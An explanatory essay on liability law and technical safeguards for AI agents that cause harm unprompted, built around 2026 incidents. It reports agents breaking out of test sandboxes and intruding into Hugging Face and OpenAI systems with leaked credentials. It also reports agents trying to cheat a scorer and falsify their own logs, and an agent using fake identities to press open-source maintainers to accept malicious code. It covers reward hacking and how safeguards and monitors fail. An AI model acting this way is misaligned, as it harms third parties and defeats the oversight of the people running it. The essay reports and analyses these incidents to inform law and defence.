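# AI Systems That Act Without a Human Wrongdoer: How Law and Technical Safeguards Treat Them Compared With Other Software

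## Tools, users, and software that chooses its own steps

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions without a person approving each one. People use agents to write software, shop online, assist with research and handle customer requests. When an agent causes harm, lawyers and engineers ask who is legally responsible and what could have prevented it.

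Lawyers and security engineers formed their expectations by working with software such as spreadsheets and web servers. When such a program is involved in harm, a lawyer expects to find a person who misused it or built it badly, and an engineer securing it expects an attacker. Neither expectation fits well with events in 2026, when agents broke into outside computer systems and published malicious code without anyone directing them to (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026).

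### The ordinary picture

A tool, in the sense used here, does nothing until a person uses it. Software can run with nobody present, as when a payroll program runs at midnight, but it runs because someone scheduled it, and it does what someone wrote. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes the legal habit that grew from this. Lawyers treat automated technology as a proxy for human intent, so the technology itself can go wrong only through a fault, a design flaw or an error of execution.

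If harm always starts with a person, a safety mechanism needs only to withstand a bad actor. A password keeps out people who do not know it, and a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making to people who ask. A court, similarly, needs only to find the person responsible. Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons says that current liability systems typically place responsibility on whoever caused the harm by a voluntary act or failure to act.

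That somebody may be a company. A legal person is a human, company or other entity that can hold rights and duties and can sue or be sued. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that an AI system is not a legal person in England and Wales, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. A victim has to look for someone responsible among the people and companies around the system. The developer is the company that trains the AI model, the deployer is the company or person that puts the model to work in a product or business, and the user gives the system its task. One company can hold more than one of these roles, and other firms are often involved. The Law Commission, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, also counts firms that prepare training data, adapt a finished model to a special job, or build the software around it.

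Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, recognizes only two kinds of thing: tools with little autonomy that a legal person controls, and highly autonomous actors that are themselves legal persons. An AI agent fits neither category because it has a good deal of autonomy but is not a legal person.

Many lawyers think this overstates the problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis *AB 316* (2025) that AI systems "are tools used by human beings that affect other human beings", and that a lawsuit need only settle which humans or companies should pay. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says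 English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

Both bodies qualified their positions. The committee conceded, in the same analysis, that some actions of an AI tool will be neither desired by its owner nor traceable to any human design choice. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's draft observed that English private law had previously had to deal with autonomy only in humans. The Law Commission takes a middle position. It considers "liability gaps", in which no person is liable for what an AI system did, possible, but says nobody can yet tell where they will arise.

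### From a task to a series of actions

Most current agents have two parts. One is a large language model, a program that has learned from great quantities of text and that takes text in and gives text back. The other is ordinary software wrapped around the model, which connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Suppose an employee types a request for the March sales file. Simplified a little, the cycle that Burgess sets out goes like this:

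1. The wrapper sends the model the request, some information about the situation, and a list of the tools available.
2. The model returns text. This could be a finished answer, but here it is an instruction to use a tool: search the shared drive for "March sales".
3. The wrapper runs the search.
4. The wrapper sends the result back to the model along with the earlier context, because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next.
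5. The model returns another instruction, perhaps to open a folder, and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, says that agents are typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the wrapper reaches a limit that a programmer set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

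So a programmer wrote the loop, but no one wrote the individual steps. In a conventional script for the same job, a programmer would have written each one, such as connecting to the drive, opening a particular folder and copying a particular file. Some systems fall between the two. Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems that include a language model but send it along "predefined code paths", and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process.

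The difference shows mainly when something goes wrong, such as when the folder is locked. A script that gets an "access denied" message either stops, because its programmer wrote an instruction to stop, or crashes, because its programmer didn't account for locked folders. Either way, an investigator can point to the line of code responsible or to the missing line. In an agent's loop, the message goes to the model as more text, and the model produces a next step. It might ask the employee for help, try another folder, or look for a password. The choice depends on numerical weights adjusted during training, and an investigator who examined the model would find no line of code that mentions passwords.

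People still make important choices when an agent picks its own steps. The model only returns text, and the wrapper that acts on that text can block any instruction before it takes effect. A deployer who gives an agent full access to the company's drive has made a decision about what the agent may do, even without choosing any of its steps.

The agent has a quality that the script lacks, usually called autonomy. The Law Commission defines it as the ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) propose five levels in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, from systems that do narrow tasks under close supervision to systems that decide and act with minimal human intervention.

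California's statutory definition also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A 2024 law defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based or otherwise engineered system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The same definition now opens section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which deals with lawsuits over harm that AI has allegedly caused. The committee read it as covering search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models, so it does not distinguish an agent from a recommendation feed.

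### Three meanings of "of its own volition"

The claim that an agent broke into a server "of its own volition" could mean at least three things, and each requires very different evidence.

Acting "of its own volition" could mean only that the system did something nobody specified. Agents do this routinely, and that is why people buy them. Soder and colleagues list the ability to work from a high-level goal, without detailed instructions, among the marks of agency. The results can be excellent, as when AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go, adopted a strategy that expert observers thought unwise but that turned out to be sound. The committee also retells a story with a ridiculous result, about a system that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was training to play a boat-racing video game. The system received rewards for points. It drove in circles in a harbor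 where point-scoring items kept reappearing, ramming other boats and catching fire, because that scored more than winning the race.

A stronger meaning is that the system keeps pursuing a goal when it meets an obstacle, taking another route if one is blocked. This can be tested without a theory of machine minds, by blocking a route and watching what the system does. Mukherjee and Chang likewise treat goal-directedness as an observable feature of how a system operates. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who take a criminological approach, borrow a pattern from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which an actor has a goal, finds the permitted route closed and substitutes another. When they write that a system "sought" something, they are reporting what its written reasoning contained, not claiming that it had a mental state. The substitute route need not be a bad one, since the pattern covers stopping safely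 and asking for help as well as using a leaked password.

The third meaning is that the system has a conscious will, and wants things as a person wants them. Very little of the law waits on this. A court hearing a negligence claim will want to know whether the defendant should have foreseen the act and taken more care, and an engineer will want to know which routes are still open. Those questions turn on unspecified actions and on persistence. The Taskforce's draft shows how far a lawyer can get without consciousness: it defined AI as technology that is autonomous, and then, as Mishcon de Reya reports, explained autonomy by unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. A system with no inner life at all could have all of those. (Crimes that require intent are more awkward, because scholars disagree about whether a court should ever ascribe intent to software.)

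### One file, five kinds of harm

The employee in the earlier example might have no right to the March sales file and plan to sell it to a competitor. If the agent finds the file and hands it over, this is misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. Nothing is wrong with the agent, which did what its user asked.

A thief and a sales manager can type the same request, so an agent can't reliably prevent attacks by refusing requests that look suspicious. Whether a request is an attack depends on who is making it and with what authority. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible innocent explanation for each of the 45 attack instructions in two standard security tests for agents. For example, someone making a down payment on a home might ask an agent to transfer $30,000 in pieces of under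 $10,000 to stay under a daily transfer limit.

Suppose the agent does refuse, but a person defeats the safeguard. The employee might reword the request or pose as an administrator until the agent complies, which practitioners call jailbreaking. Or an outsider might hide an instruction to email the sales folder in a document that the agent reads while working for an honest employee, which is called indirect prompt injection. Siu and colleagues distinguish the two because a jailbreaker is entitled to give the agent orders, though not that one, whereas text in a stray document carries no authority. Both still count as misuse, since there is a human wrongdoer to look for even when the user is innocent.

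In a malfunction, nobody intends harm. Suppose the drive is slow to respond, the wrapper's code retries without limit, and the requests take the drive down for the whole office. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists unbounded retry loops among operator-side failures. Such a loop is an old kind of bug that could also occur in software without AI.

In another example, the file an agent is asked to deliver is in a locked folder. The agent searches the drive, finds a colleague's password in an old script, logs in as the colleague and delivers the file. It has completed a legitimate task by harmful means. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes this type of behavior, in which an agent meets the letter of the request but breaks limits the user left unstated. Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, as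 early as March 2026, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks began probing public data providers for security weaknesses when normal retrieval failed.

Mukherjee and Chang give a larger example in which a user asks for a report on market trends and the agent sends out other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. A victim cannot sue any of the agents, and the user's request is poor evidence against the user because it was lawful and vague.

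Finally, the agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. For example, it delivers the March sales file but finds folder permissions that look untidy along the way. It then rewrites them for the whole company, which locks out half the staff. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a support agent, asked why one user cannot log in, starts changing the password rules for other people in the organization.

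Self-directed harm is harm from an action that the AI system selected and that no developer, deployer or user asked for or wanted. Its two main forms are harmful means and unassigned goals, which can be hard to tell apart. Siu and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that has a grocery budget and buys an expensive blender. If the agent is still shopping for groceries, the blender is one stray action. If it has abandoned the groceries and taken up shopping in general, its goal has changed. The receipt would be the same in both cases. The folder permissions are a similar case, because rewriting them in order to reach the sales file would have been a harmful means. An investigator would need the agent's logs and written reasoning to tell which form occurred, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rightly distinguish evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it did.

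Self-directed harm also differs from malfunction, though some well-known classifications do not separate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists loss of human control under malfunctions, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. That grouping seems too coarse for questions of liability or engineering. The retry loop failed at its task, and repairing it gives the company a better agent, whereas the agent that used a colleague's password succeeded at its task, and more skill would not by itself make it stop. Some events are hard to place in either category. If the model confuses two similar names and sends a customer the wrong file, it has selected an action that nobody wanted, which fits the wording of self-directed harm, yet most people would call it a mistake.

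The legal test can change depending on whether a person misused the AI or the AI acted autonomously. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* summarizes the Taskforce's reading of English law. On that reading, a defendant's liability for someone else's misuse depends on whether the defendant could and should have prevented it. If the AI acted autonomously, the Taskforce considers the developer or deployer liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

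## What AI agents have done without being told to

The best-documented case of AI agents causing harm without being told to happened in July 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the break-in, and the company did not connect it with its own agents until a week after it ended.

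Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of three researchers who examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. The researchers were from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks.

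### The task OpenAI set

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. Each exercise names a target program and a flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to METR, the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

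Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but let the agents install software through an internal package service. It had also omitted the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks, to measure everything the models could do.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to attack through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Most of the trouble started with those 198, which made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another.

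About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards.

### From a message board to a break-in

On July 8, agents got past the network restrictions and reached the internet. That evening, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a note asking for ideas where agents in other sandboxes could find it. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but within a few hours more than 50 of them were exchanging messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

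The main subject was cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any exercise, but they held off submitting it. They had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that got its flag in the wrong way. So hundreds of agents spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate. They built easier versions of the target programs, looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and collected clues about the scorer.

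The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might contain clues. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed online and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to take part, about 700 in all. According to OpenAI, they went from having access to one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of connected servers, in under 13 hours.

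By the time Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, they had run code on 41 of its server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data, some of which they put in public datasets. They had also taken credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and had made use of two bystanders, a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another firm's storage service. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a cluster there.

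Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it was harmed by the intrusion itself, the exposure of private data, and the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding servers.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on July 16. By then, the company knew from a log of more than 17,000 events that an AI agent system had carried out the attack "end to end", but it didn't know whose system it was. It supposed that a human attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloadable model with no restrictions, and it reported the intrusion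 to law enforcement.

Safeguards based on the same assumption then hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the log. When the company asked commercial AI models to analyze it, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, a model it could run on its own computers.

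OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced after the break-in, and the companies combined their investigations. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

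### What the agents wrote while they did it

OpenAI instructed the agents to attack one program through one flaw. Breaking into Hugging Face fell outside those instructions in both target and method, so this was not misuse, and nobody had jailbroken the agents. It was also more than a malfunction like a retry loop, because some agents noted in their reasoning that they were out of bounds and continued anyway. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized", and added, "Yet goal solution."

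Another agent stopped at first, writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" because its task concerned the exercise and not Hugging Face. Then a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorization and went ahead. This resembles indirect prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text that carries no authority, except that the text here came from another agent rather than an outsider with a plan.

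Most of the conduct fits the fourth of the cases described earlier, a legitimate task with harmful means. But some of it had drifted toward a goal that nobody assigned. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat. An agent under pressure to go through with one of these wrote that its gut feeling was against it, weighed the benefit to the group, and concluded: "We'll honor." OpenAI had set each agent a single exercise, and an agent that gives up its own chance of passing for the sake of the group is no longer doing that job. (The drift was not complete. Several of the volunteers had already concluded that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.)

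A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began and found that more than 90 percent quickly joined it, though some perhaps only briefly.

OpenAI and METR differ a little on why the agents broke in. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The break-in was useless to them either way, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had already computed.

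METR's evidence about reasoning deserves some caution. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates under review, agreed to the list of questions, and could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note saying so. To get through the transcripts, the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

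None of this casts much doubt on the main facts, because Hugging Face recorded the intrusion itself and attributed it to autonomous agents before anyone knew where the agents had come from.

### The UK test and the fake identities

Less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, a similar incident occurred in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running seven models through a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28.

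In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the volunteers who maintain the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

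On July 28, AISI's staff noticed from their monitoring that data was leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The agent was still trying to solve the challenge, as a human had instructed, so this is again a case of harmful means. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because genies in stories grant wishes literally and ignore what the wisher plainly meant.

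AISI left more to the agents' judgment than OpenAI did. It deliberately gave them open internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything, and it did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. But AISI says this does not fully explain what happened, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

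The agent seems to have concluded that the developers it was dealing with were part of the exercise. Yet iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of reasoning in which it judged that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real".

In its report, AISI called the evidence about the agent's beliefs mixed and could not say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were reaching the real world. If the agent thought the developers were part of the exercise, it still chose to deceive without being told to, but it may not have meant to deceive real people. When the report came out, AISI was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI and was arranging an independent review by METR.

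### Other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement had already prompted other companies to review their records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to others. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts the scan had missed, dating from January 2026 and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so the number of publicly known cases is probably a poor guide to how many have occurred.

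Some incidents may involve much less choice by the agent than the attack on Hugging Face did. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular, a testing partner, mistakenly gave some OpenAI models internet access and that the models hacked a real target. Suppose a tester tells an agent to attack a practice network without realizing that it is connected to a real one. An agent that strays into the real network may, as far as it can tell, be doing what it was asked to do. The tester's mistake then accounts for most of the harm, and the event is closer to a malfunction than to self-directed harm. The case is different if the agent has evidence that a system is real and off limits but continues.

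Meta has made a disclosure similar to Anthropic's. In October 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that a false tip had gone to the police during testing. An agent that can send messages can cause this kind of harm without breaking into any system.

### Were the agents "rogue", or the testers careless?

Some security specialists see little new here. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons of the Hugging Face incident are the old ones of isolating anything that runs code and monitoring credentials closely. It accepts that the speed and autonomy were new, but says the techniques were not. A blunter version of this argument is that the word "rogue" understates companies' responsibility, because people turned the safeguards off, set exercises that could not be solved, and left a way out.

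OpenAI's own account strongly supports this reading. A team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security response did not know what it meant. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages and probing the network, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the package service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day.

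Better precautions would very likely have helped, too. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test agents. AISI likewise admits that it kept treating open internet access as an acceptable risk after the models had become too capable for that judgment to hold.

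All of this explains how the agents were able to do what they did better than it explains why they did it. In the UK test, Mythos 5 acted against real targets in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models did so in none of the remaining 44. If the permissions and the test design fully explained the behavior, the models would probably have behaved more alike. The numbers are small, and the faulty instructions may not have been spread evenly across the models, so the gap could be somewhat misleading. But agents also behaved differently from one another in the Hugging Face incident, where a few read the same message board as the rest and declined.

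Agents have also resorted to hacking in exercises where nobody had mentioned attacking anything. On May 8, in a training exercise, an OpenAI agent was told to complete a spreadsheet that depended on some online files. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible as set. After working at the problem for a long time, it tried and failed to break through the internal package service to reach the files. In another exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, and changed the time from there.

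These examples point to another human contribution, which seems more important than the permissions. Developers train agents by rewarding successful results, and the agent that changed the time received a reward. So did an agent that was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original but exploited a weakness in the test to copy it. Its reasoning included the question "but allowed?" and the answer "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during a training run that helped produce the experimental model. No one at OpenAI wanted the model to learn this, but the company's training process rewarded it for doing so. In that sense, humans contributed to the agents' choices in July even though no human made them.

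Agents may behave differently outside tests, where safeguards are normally on and most tasks have solutions. OpenAI and AISI both stress that their test conditions differed from ordinary use, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere. That may be too reassuring as a general statement about agents. The data-retrieval agents that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe were doing ordinary work in March 2026 when they began probing public data providers for weaknesses. In April, a coding agent deleted the live production database of a company called PocketOS. Both events were much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but they show that an agent can cause trouble nobody asked for even when it hasn't been given an impossible hacking exercise.

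## Technical safeguards built against human misusers

Companies that run AI systems rely on seven common safeguards: refusal of harmful requests, checks on who the user is, permission limits, isolation from outside networks, human approval of actions, activity monitoring and shutdown. Most are older than AI agents, and engineers designed them mainly to stop people, such as a thief with a stolen password. Some work nearly as well when the agent itself chooses a harmful action, because they limit which actions are possible regardless of who chooses them. Others check only the user or the request, so there is little for them to detect when both are innocent.

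Developers have begun to treat misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, covers them in different chapters and puts its jailbreaking tests under misuse.

### Refusing harmful requests

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes how developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but may answer a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as any other. People then rate the model's answers, and the developer trains a second program to predict those ratings. The developer uses this program's scores to adjust the model so that it is less likely to give the kinds of answers people rated as harmful. Many companies also add classifiers, separate programs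 that inspect requests or answers and block the dangerous ones.

In the earlier example of the sales file, a classifier that screens requests finds nothing wrong, because the employee asked for an ordinary file. The search for a colleague's password comes several rounds later, in text that the model wrote. A classifier can inspect that text too, and OpenAI's blocking safeguards now check the model's actions as well as users' requests, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But harm is harder to recognize in the model's actions. Logging in to a shared drive is an everyday action, and it is wrong here only because the password belongs to someone else.

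The training keeps more of its value than the filter because it affects how the model chooses every step. A few agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face even though OpenAI had left its usual filters off. But training only makes harmful actions less likely, and its effect can fade during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, though further training helped. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's view in November 2026 was that nobody could yet rely on alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended) alone to prevent harm.

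### Checking who the user is

Online services ask for a password, a payment card or an API key, which is a code that identifies the customer whose software is making a request. Desai and Riedl note that companies offering automated phone calls require an account, so an agent can't easily make anonymous bomb threats through them.

AI developers also use identity to decide how much help to give. According to a May summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), people OpenAI has verified as defenders of computer systems get fewer refusals under its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and the most permissive model is for authorized attack testing. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI was running vetted programs called Daybreak for cyber defense and Rosalind for the life sciences.

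These programs are a reasonable way to tell apart a thief and a sales manager who type the same request. They don't address an agent's own choices, and they could make the results of a bad choice slightly worse. Suppose a hospital's security engineer passes every check and gives an agent an honest task, and the agent goes beyond it. The developer was right about who the engineer was, but the agent is now running with fewer refusals because the engineer passed the checks.

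Identity checks help after an incident, because a victim can learn from an account name whose agent was involved. Hugging Face lacked that information for about a week in July. But if an agent uses a leaked credential, the account name will lead investigators to the wrong person. Desai and Riedl propose that developers train agents to disclose that they are AI agents acting on a user's behalf, partly so that a business can decide whether to deal with them.

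### The agent as an insider

Security staff have long dealt with a version of this problem with insiders, who are employees or contractors with valid access. A payroll clerk, for example, might copy salary records to sell. The clerk's password is correct and opening those records is part of the job, so a login check won't stop the theft. Employers respond by giving each person only the access the job requires, splitting sensitive tasks between two people, and keeping logs. They also make it known that they dismiss and prosecute offenders.

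An AI agent inside a company has much the same standing as a clerk. Before OpenAI releases a model, its employees use it for real work, and the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk and watches especially for data leaving the company.

OpenAI also describes an incident that closely resembles insider behavior. An agent found that a computing resource it had been using was gone. Without a good reason, it began logging in to other machines under its owner's name and also tried machines belonging to other employees. The attempts on the other employees' machines failed. OpenAI rated the incident low in severity, but the agent could get into its owner's machines because it had the owner's access.

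The comparison fails on deterrence. Fear of prison may keep a clerk from misusing records, but Desai and Riedl point out that software is not aware of penalties in the way a person is. They warn against treating the negative scores used in training as a kind of pain. A manager also cannot check an agent for the debts or grievances that sometimes precede an insider's theft, because when an agent causes harm, it is often just carrying out its assignment.

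An employer can, however, watch an agent far more closely than most employees would tolerate. It can read everything the agent writes while working and rehearse the job with it beforehand. OpenAI does both. According to 日本時事新聞, before staff use a new model, the company replays records of past work in Codex, its coding agent, to see how the model behaves.

### Permission limits

A permission limit is a rule that a computer system checks before it carries out an action. An account might be allowed to read a folder but not change it, or to spend up to $200. The check doesn't depend on motive, so it stops a thief, a careless employee and an AI agent equally well. This makes permissions one of the better defenses against harm that an AI system causes without a human wrongdoer.

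The weakness of these safeguards is that people set them with other people in mind. A company may leave a shared drive open because it trusts employees not to look in every folder, or leave a password in an old script because nobody has ever looked for one. An agent that keeps trying will find more of these openings than a typical employee would. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while a model built for very long tasks often kept looking for a way around it. A company that upgrades to a better model without changing its settings could therefore become less safe.

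After the July attack, OpenAI reduced the "standing privileges" in its research systems, meaning access that an account holds all the time rather than only when a job needs it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Agents had used one of them, the internal package service, as a message board and to reach the internet.

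### Can software bind an agent more tightly than law binds a person?

Desai and Riedl think that limits of this kind answer many of the fears about AI agents. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, controls a human agent mainly through consequences. A human agent can still choose to go beyond what the client authorized and risk losing pay, becoming personally liable for the deal or even being prosecuted.

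Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests. If a request lacks a valid credential or exceeds a limit, the receiving program returns an error and does not carry out the request. Desai and Riedl call this restraint "arguably stronger" than the way the law would discipline a human agent.

Their best example concerns an absent-minded historian who asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have driven each other's prices up. (A book about flies did reach roughly that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent places the order, the seller's program requests payment from the card company, and the card company's program declines because the price is above the historian's credit limit. The card company did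 not have to foresee or understand the agent's mistake to block the purchase.

Desai and Riedl add that commerce has a second safeguard in chargebacks, which reverse a payment. Sellers can also refuse to deal with a company whose agents cause too many chargebacks.

This is fairly convincing for shopping, but a software limit blocks only what exceeds the number someone chose. The credit limit that blocks a $24 million book would probably allow a $2,400 one. Desai and Riedl themselves mention a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery, without asking, although it was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. The reporter learned of the purchase from a credit card notification.

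The argument also weakens when an agent can operate a whole computer. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that an agent with access to the command line can run any command its user could, which removes the barrier of giving it only a few narrow APIs. For such agents, they fall back on authentication and refusal training, and their discussion turns to malicious users. They cite case studies of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, in which such users had started all the malicious behavior. But the agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 had working credentials, and no malicious user had sent them.

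Online shopping is also unusually well protected, because the buyer, the seller and the bank all lose from a mistaken sale, so each has reason to build checks. No bank protected the volunteers whom an agent tried to deceive in the UK test, and Hugging Face can't reverse the copying of its private data.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the same body of law but is less optimistic. It identifies problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty between agents and the people they serve, and concludes that using agents reliably will require new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl partly agree about loyalty. They imagine an agent told to buy a record player for under $450. It pays $350 for a model that another shop sells for $300, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user overpays by $50 even though the agent stayed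 within every limit, so they want developers to make loyalty an aim of training.

### Isolation from outside networks

Engineers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. A sandbox restricts code in the same way whether a criminal or an AI agent wrote it, so isolation is better suited than most safeguards to harm that an agent causes on its own. But a sandbox that is good enough for ordinary software may not contain an agent that spends hours looking for a way out.

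An internal OpenAI test illustrates the problem, though its outcome was mild. OpenAI asked a model to improve its result on a public contest in training small language models and to post its findings only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which said to post on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its method. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

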